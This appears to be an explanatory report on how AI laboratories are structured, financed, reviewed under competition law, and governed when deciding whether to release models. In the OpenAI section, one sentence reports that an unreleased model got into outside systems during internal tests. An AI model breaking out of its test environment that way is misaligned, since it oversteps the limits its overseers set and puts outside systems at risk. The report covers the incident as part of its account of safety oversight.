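| Anthropic, November 2026 | PBC with the Trust and founder control | About $94 billion at its listing, and $26 billion sold privately |

Investors have funded companies that may put other goals ahead of profit. Anthropic's listing was the biggest ever, according to Parekh, although the investors who bought shares could not choose the board.

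However, the sums do not show what the structure cost. Anthropic might have sold the same shares at a higher price if they had carried real voting power, but nobody can observe that price. Investors may also have accepted unusual terms only because they were desperate to own part of an AI company. Venture capital firms normally insist on board seats to reduce their risk, but *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) argues that the fear of missing out on AI had become irrational. If that enthusiasm fades, the same structures could become much more expensive.

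Investors worry about structure when something goes wrong. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, partly because even the directors chosen by the Trust owe duties to stockholders, TIME reported in 2024. That answer would reassure an investor, but it also gives the public less reason to rely on the Trust.

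Lévesque argues that the need for capital eventually pushes every AI company towards profit, whatever its legal form. OpenAI fits this argument well, since it gave up its profit caps to raise money. Anthropic fits it less well because, although it took billions from large technology companies, it sold them shares without votes and kept the Trust when it listed.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

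A laboratory inside a rich group can avoid outside investors, but the group then controls its budget and can redirect its work. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, accepted this trade-off when it joined Google in 2014. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had stopped backing the company by late 2012, partly because it had become too expensive, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Hassabis disliked fundraising and agreed to the sale, though he was not enthusiastic about joining Google.

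Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board to oversee DeepMind's work. In remarks carried by the Oxford Martin School, Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, said that DeepMind chose Google partly because of this promise. He believed that another bidder had offered better financial terms, but said he had not been privy to the negotiations. The two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a report in The Economist's magazine 1843, relayed by 9to5Google, the agreement gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

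The agreement was legally weak because Google was the party most likely to breach it, and DeepMind was the company entitled to complain. Once Google owned DeepMind, it could normally choose DeepMind's directors. Giving an independent outsider the right to enforce the agreement would have helped, but the terms are not public, so it is unclear whether anyone had that right. DeepMind also declined to say who sat on the board.

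Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. They persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion to the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree, according to Axios's report on Mallaby's book. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fudzilla (2021). Hoffman's $1 billion would not have lasted long anyway, since OpenAI's leaders already thought in 2019 that they would need about ten times as much.

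In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025 and builds the Gemini models that Google puts in its products. It remains a subsidiary of Alphabet, and no charity or trust chooses its directors. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had begun to delay publication of some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

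Alphabet's money has helped DeepMind's research by letting it work for years on problems with no immediate product, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which its AlphaFold system does. In early 2026, when OpenAI was already testing adverts, Hassabis said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money from advertising.

DeepMind's founders could not keep control over how others use their work. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary, covers the resignation of researcher Alex Turner, who said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary points out that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen.

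### Meta under a controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg has most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can reorganise AI research without worrying that shareholders will replace him or the board. For a decade Meta's best-known laboratory was FAIR, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun set up in 2013 to do long-term research and publish it openly. In June 2025 Zuckerberg created a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired from the data company Scale AI while buying 49% of it. In August Meta divided the new organisation into four groups, including FAIR. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, and in November LeCun said he was leaving to start his own company.

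An ordinary chief executive could have done all this too, but might have had to convince shareholders that it was wise. Zuckerberg has ignored shareholders before. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged him to limit spending on the metaverse, his plan for shared virtual worlds. Meta cut staff soon afterwards, but the metaverse division's losses rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. The power that let Zuckerberg keep funding the metaverse also lets him spend heavily on AI research that may not pay off for years.

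Mark Zuckerberg's choices also affect outside researchers. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued that one "rogue" technology giant might keep AI development open by sharing its models with smaller firms. They gave Meta as an example but doubted that its openness would last. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

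Meta's board has continued to accommodate Zuckerberg. In October 2026, Fortune reported that he had told the directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions, and that the company had responded with a new class of stock.

### xAI's changes of form

xAI has changed its legal form more often than any of its main rivals. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company and became a benefit corporation a month later, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nevada law then required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

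xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it. In the same month it raised $6 billion, though there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change. It then described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and did so again as late as May 2025. The change became public only that August.

xAI bought Musk's social network, X, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026). The deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a business with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue of its own. In July 2026 xAI took the name SpaceXAI, and Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026)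 reported Musk's explanation that it would no longer be a separate company under SpaceX.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Texas law now governs the parent's internal affairs. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) states that Musk's shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board for as long as any of those shares exist.

The merger gave xAI funding from within its own group, as DeepMind had from Google. In 2025 SpaceX's satellite internet business earned about $7.2 billion before interest, tax and certain other costs. Its AI business lost about $1.2 billion on the same measure, which excludes the cost of building data centres. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

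The merger with SpaceX did not stop most of xAI's co-founders from leaving between February and late March 2026. Musk said the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, complained that the listing documents had not mentioned the departures. Musk can choose SpaceX's directors, but like OpenAI's old board, he cannot make scientists stay.

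SpaceX is negotiating a merger with Tesla, and both companies had formed special board committees for it by October 2026. The merger could dilute Musk's control somewhat, because he has about 20% of the votes at Tesla, compared with 84% at SpaceX. Parekh estimates that he would have about 74% of the votes in the combined company if his extra votes carried over.

### Does protection from shareholders help research?

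People who favour protecting managers from dismissal by shareholders argue that research takes years and is hard for outsiders to judge. Shareholders see a laboratory's costs every quarter but may not understand what its researchers are learning, so managers who can lose their jobs will cut research first. Critics reply that managers also waste money, and that shareholders' power to replace them is one of the few ways to stop a bad project. Zuckerberg's metaverse and DeepMind's protein research both needed someone willing to pay for years without a profit, and it was hard to tell beforehand which would work.

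Studies of larger groups of companies give some support to both sides. The economist Shai Bernstein studied nearly 2,000 technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and compared those that listed with those that withdrew their filings. He found that listing reduced the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40%, measured by citations from later patents. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. But the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

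Studies disagree about whether protecting companies from hostile takeovers helps or harms innovation. In 2013 Julian Atanassov found that companies produced fewer patents, and that their patents were cited less, after their states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian later compared companies where shareholder votes on takeover defences were very close, and found that the defences increased innovation. Their method is better at separating cause from coincidence, but only for companies where the vote was close.

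Lindsay Baran, Arno Forst and Tony Via found that dual-class companies innovated more in the years shortly after listing, but within about six to ten years the disadvantages of unequal votes began to outweigh the benefits. Ritter's finding that dual-class technology companies had strong early returns fits this pattern, but it concerns share prices, not research. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in 2009 that the wider the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake, the more often managers made acquisitions that reduced the company's value. If AI companies follow the same pattern, founder control would be more useful at Anthropic and SpaceX now than in 2036. Meta listed in 2012 and Google in 2004, so both are past the point where the disadvantages tended to outweigh the benefits.

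Applying these averages to a handful of AI companies is risky. Patents are a poor measure of research at laboratories that keep their best methods secret, and few companies in the older studies spent nearly as much on research. The AI companies also differ in talent, money and computing power, any of which could matter more than their legal form. Azoulay and colleagues expect control of computing power and data to determine which firms lead.

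Important advances have come from several kinds of company. In 2017, researchers at Google, an ordinary corporation, invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI used it to build its first GPT model while still a charity, and had become a capped-profit company by the time it launched ChatGPT.

Comparing one company before and after a change of form would remove some of these differences, but other things usually change at the same time. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it also gained money and computing power from Microsoft. DeepMind merged with Google Brain just as ChatGPT's success was pushing the whole industry to move faster. xAI's loss of benefit status in 2024 would be a cleaner case because the same founder was in charge before and after. However, xAI also raised $6 billion that month and had been a benefit corporation for only thirteen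 months.

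## How does the structure of AI companies affect competition?

Competition authorities can block a merger, but most of the big deals between AI laboratories and technology companies are not mergers. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI without buying control of it, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The structures that protect these laboratories' missions are part of the reason, because when a charity or a trust keeps investors from choosing the board, it is hard to prove that any investor controls the company.

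### When influence counts as a merger

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large purchases in advance, so that officials can object before they are completed. But the reporting rule covers only voting shares and assets, so an investor can buy billions of dollars' worth of non-voting shares in an AI laboratory without reporting it.

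UK merger law can cover investors with less than full control of a company. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, recognises three levels of control. An investor with material influence can affect a company's commercial policy, for instance by threatening to withdraw a loan. An investor with de facto control can determine that policy without a majority of the votes, and an investor with a controlling interest has a majority. Reaching any of these levels, or moving up from one to the next, can count as a merger.

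The deal must also be big and recent enough. In 2024 the target company needed UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. The CMA had four months to send a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, starting from the deal or from when its main facts became public, whichever was later.

### The British decisions

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, about two weeks after Altman returned as chief executive, because Microsoft's part in his return suggested that it might have gained control of OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By 2023 it was too late to review that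 earlier influence, and only a step up to de facto control could still count as a merger.

Microsoft's rights over the board were weak. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint a director of OpenAI's charity, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. Internal documents suggested Microsoft had influenced the events of November 2023 but had not directed them. It had very little direct contact with the directors and gave its views on the new board only through Altman. Still, the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

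Computing power gave Microsoft more leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. But in September 2024 it gave examples of how Microsoft had used its position over five critical inputs, though the CMA redacted what these were. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft did later accept OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT on Apple devices.

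In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. By then OpenAI had found other investors, arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks and gained the right to buy some computing power elsewhere. The CMA therefore had no new merger to review, and it did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition.

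Critics suspected political pressure behind the CMA's decision. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quoted Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said the technology industry had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The decision came only one day after the CMA formally opened its inquiry, but the CMA had been collecting evidence for over a year. On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it was loosening its exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing. If the investigation encouraged that change, it helped competition without a formal order.

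The CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because the deal was too small. Amazon had invested $4 billion and could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) left open whether this amounted to material influence. Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* lists this right, but the full decision redacts it. Such a right can deter other buyers, who may not want to prepare an expensive bid that Amazon can beat.

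The sales threshold would hardly be an obstacle now. Parliament has raised it to £100 million, but that is only about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Google's investment in Anthropic failed a different part of the test. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, because it had no votes and no board seat, and other investors had similar rights to consult the managers. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Staff at the two companies were often in touch, but mostly about technical matters. The CMA asked about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic replied that, as far as it knew, no trustee had ever worked at Google. Google has since promised Anthropic far more money, so the decision is a poor guide to their relationship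 today.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but allowed | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside the CMA's powers | UK sales and market share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024: outside the CMA's powers | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside the CMA's powers | Microsoft had influence since 2019 but had not gained control |

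### What American officials found in the contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. A year later, the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) described those partnerships. It did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and it left out many of the company names to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding concerns.

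The laboratories had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' own cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". In 2023, for example, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount that Amazon was investing. Suppose that each dollar of cloud sales costs Amazon 60 cents to provide. The stake then really costs Amazon

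$4 billion − 0.4 × $4 billion = $2.4 billion

A pension fund would have to pay the full $4 billion for the same stake. Amazon loses its advantage if it could have sold the computing capacity to another customer, as it probably could during a shortage. But when capacity is plentiful, a cloud company can afford to outbid ordinary investors.

Some partnership terms made it harder for a laboratory to compete with its cloud partner. In at least one partnership, the laboratory could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a much better version for its own customers. Changing cloud providers was also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud and was apparently still moving it 17 months later.

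The cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. At least one could see how many customers bought directly from its partner laboratory, and it tracked the laboratory's revenue weekly. A cloud company also planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. All three cloud companies build models that compete with their partners', and one internal document mentioned the risk of "cloning" a partner's research.

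It is less clear that the partnerships hurt other laboratories. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power. But AI chips were scarce everywhere that year, so the startups might have had trouble anyway. The staff treated access to computing power as something to watch, but did not claim to have proved harm. OpenAI's 2026 contract with Microsoft ended the strictest exclusivity terms.

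### Hiring the staff without buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, the startup that made the chatbot Pi, including Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It did not buy Inflection, which carried on as a separate company.

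A deal to hire a company's staff and license its technology can avoid the American merger reporting rules. Hiring people is not a purchase of shares or assets, and a non-exclusive licence usually isn't either, because the owner can still license the technology to others.

British law made it harder for Microsoft to avoid merger review. The CMA explained in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that an "enterprise" means business activities, not a legal entity, and that a team with the right knowledge might qualify even without other assets. Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, so the deal was a merger. It also met the 25% test, based on visits to chatbot websites, because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI therefore helped make the Inflection deal reviewable, although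 it was not enough to make the OpenAI partnership itself reviewable.

The CMA let the deal stand because Pi had few users and had been unable to keep attracting more. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, which competitors could copy if customers wanted it. The outcome might have been different for a stronger startup.

The American authorities are now investigating a much bigger deal. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence from Groq, a startup that designs chips for running trained models. It hired Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the deal at $17 billion. Groq was worth about $7 billion beforehand, according to 许, in *规避反垄断审查？*, a Chinese article based on The New York Times's reporting. Paying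 so much for a licence that others can also buy suggests that Nvidia got much of what it would have got by buying Groq.

Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed in September that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid scrutiny. Nvidia says the deal supports innovation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. Groq still operates independently. 许 writes that officials might find nothing wrong, and that they could fine Nvidia but were not expected to undo the deal. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had said in January 2026 that his agency was also reviewing such deals.

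The fine for failing to report a purchase may not deter companies. The maximum is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $20 million a year, which is roughly a thousandth of what Nvidia paid.

### Sharing a director with a competitor

Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Someone in that position could carry secrets between them or persuade both to compete less hard. The government does not have to prove that either happened. The Act makes exceptions for companies that barely compete, for example if either one's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales.

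Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. He also co-founded Inflection in 2022. Microsoft's revenue in 2023 was about $212 billion, so the 2% exception would have covered up to roughly $4.2 billion of sales that competed with OpenAI's. ChatGPT was a few months old when Hoffman left OpenAI's board, so holding both seats was probably lawful. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend now that both companies sell AI assistants to businesses.

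It was less clear whether section 8 covered Microsoft's non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, because the section mentions only directors and officers. According to FTC staff, Microsoft expected to keep receiving information from OpenAI even after giving up the observer seat, and OpenAI planned regular meetings with its partners. Competitors that use such meetings to coordinate prices or launches can break the general ban on anticompetitive agreements, regardless of who sits on the board.

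### Should the law separate clouds from laboratories?

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, divides the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and every AI laboratory depends on them. A company that sells cloud computing and also builds models has a reason to favour its own models and to keep rivals short of computing capacity. Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust cases alone are not enough to address these problems.

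Narechania and Sitaraman draw their remedies from the regulation of railways, banks and telephone networks. Structural separation would stop a company in one layer of the AI industry from owning a business in another. Congress imposed a similar rule in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A milder rule would let a cloud company build models but make it serve competing laboratories on equal terms. They also favour public computing capacity that does not depend on the large cloud companies.

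The companies reply that partnerships create competition. In The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, an Amazon spokesperson said the investment was "helping to spur entry". Amazon has an interest in saying so, but the CMA also accepted that partnerships can help laboratories get scarce computing power and bring models to market faster. OpenAI could hardly have challenged Google without Microsoft's money and computers.

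A ban only on partnerships could help Google, which already has chips, a cloud business, a laboratory and popular applications inside one group. A consistent separation rule would also have to split Google DeepMind from Google's cloud business, and DeepMind would again need outside money, which its founders struggled to raise before 2014.

But a laboratory's need for money and computing power does not justify every term in these contracts. Anthropic could have used Amazon's money without promising Amazon the first chance to make a counteroffer. A cloud company can also be a good supplier without using its partner's confidential data to build a competing model. Rules on equal access and on the use of partners' data would address the best-documented problems in the FTC study while still letting laboratories raise money from cloud companies.

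### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

Safety can require less competition. If several laboratories believe they are moving too fast, each may be afraid to slow down alone because the others would take its customers. They could agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back products may be forming a cartel.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn the most obvious kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit production. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. People who lose money can sue for three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst offences. The section applies only to agreements, so a company may decide on its own to delay its model indefinitely.

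Under US antitrust law, good intentions do not excuse an agreement to restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price because it said cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts would reject the same argument from AI laboratories that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous.

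An agreement can break competition law even if it doesn't involve prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement about diesel emissions. Those companies agreed to make their products less clean than they could have been, whereas AI laboratories would be trying to make theirs safer. But the cases show that an agreement about the pace of technical progress can be illegal.

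In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead, typically once that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" at building AGI. OpenAI could lawfully stop its own project and publish its safety research for everyone. But the Charter leaves the details to agreements with the other project, so two leading competitors would be agreeing that one of them should leave the market. An open merger, reviewed by the competition authorities, would be legally safer, though the authorities might well object.

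On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better.

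If competitors bound one another to this limit, they would be capping the quality of their products. Their best argument would be that customers buy more AI when they trust it, so a common safety standard makes the market larger. A court can weigh that argument under the rule of reason because it is about competition. The court would also ask whether the limit made AI safer and whether something less restrictive would work as well.

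Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026. He gave Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If he is right, a perplexity limit would be hard to defend in court, since it would restrict competition without making AI much safer.

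Kaplan's step was legally much safer than the limit he was discussing, because publishing a test result leaves every company free to train what it wants. Competitors can usually also work together legally on better tests, but the risk grows if they exchange private plans for future models or launch dates.

| What laboratories might do | Position in American law |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay a model | Lawful |
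| Develop safety tests together and publish the results | Usually lawful |
| Adopt a voluntary safety standard through an open process | Courts weigh benefits against harm |
| Agree not to release or train models above a certain level | High risk |
| Lobby together for a law that limits all of them | Generally protected |

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer gives some reassurance, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue. European law is somewhat more flexible because it exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers, if the restrictions are necessary and leave enough competition.

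The government can also give stronger protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the federal government sponsors for national defence, which the act defines broadly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials would have to approve and supervise an AI agreement, and the companies would have to stay within its terms. Congress could instead set the limit itself, in which case the laboratories would not need an agreement.

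## Who inside the company decides whether an AI model is safe to release?

An AI company can legally delay releasing a model for as long as it likes, so it matters who in the company can order a delay. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives normally decide whether to release a model, and directors supervise them. Each company has published a framework describing how it tests models for the most serious dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and who acts on the results.

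### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff test new models against two levels of danger, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, studies the results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the recommendation, so testers who want more time cannot force a delay.

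The 2025 version also gave management more room to approve a release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release against management's wishes. Any company's board can overrule its chief executive, but this committee can do so without first persuading the rest of the board.

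Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, when OpenAI made it independent of management. Its members were then Zico Kolter, the chair; Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter was the only AI researcher among them. The other three also sat on the company's board after the restructuring.

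The delays Kolter described in court are the only known cases of the committee changing a decision. OpenAI has also stopped work before the release stage, pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had got into outside systems during internal tests, which a check just before release would have come too late to prevent.

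### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the July 2026 version was still current in early December. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, including some that only its staff can use. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

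Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but it does not write a full Risk Report for each release. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves the relevant release decisions. The first two people in that job, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, belonged to the same small group of founders as the chief executive.

The process changes if Anthropic considers the danger from the whole industry high, but a major reason for proceeding is that its own models add little to it. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. This gives the Trust a veto in the case where competition is most likely to distort the company's judgment. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether their own decision needs the Trust's approval.

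In other cases the Trust mostly advises. Since April 2026 it has had a right to regular briefings, and it can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The board must also consult the Trust before changing the policy. The August 2026 report covered "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of that report and should at least request one next time.

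An outside review can find problems that the company's managers missed or accepted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right. METR published its review in May, about three months after the report, and had no power to stop a release.

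Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It rewrote this policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now promises only to delay a highly capable model in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe.

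### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. The April 2026 version added lower levels that trigger an earlier assessment, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

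According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other groups review the products that use the models. A separate AGI Futures Council, which includes senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, also contributes to this work. Google does not describe the council as having a veto over individual releases.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
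|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and reviewers | Testing and safety staff |
| Who approves | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule them | The Foundation's safety committee; the company's board | The board; also the Trust if the case rests on rivals' risks | Senior management; Alphabet's board |
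| What reaches directors | The safety committee oversees decisions | Risk Reports, after approval | Some Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council |
| What outsiders see | Safety reports on major models | Redacted Risk Reports, safety reports and some outside reviews | Safety reports on major models |

### What must directors watch?

Directors can leave release decisions to executives, but under Delaware law they cannot ignore how executives make those decisions. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million in fines and repayments after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for not preventing it. The Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement, but said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the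 law. It also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court gave directors' duty of oversight its present form. Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so a company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages for it.

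*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows that directors can be sued for failing to monitor safety. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. But according to the lawsuit, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report problems to it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

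Directors rarely lose these cases because the plaintiff must prove bad faith. A board that has a committee, receives regular reports and discusses them has usually done enough, even if it badly misjudges the danger. Courts are also reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages, since deciding which risks are worth taking is a large part of a director's job.

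Model safety is probably a central risk for OpenAI and Anthropic. They sell little except AI, much as Blue Bell sold only ice cream, and a model that helped someone commit mass murder could ruin either company. Laws such as California's now regulate this risk directly, so it is harder for directors to call it just a business risk, as they might once have done. The argument is a little weaker for Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

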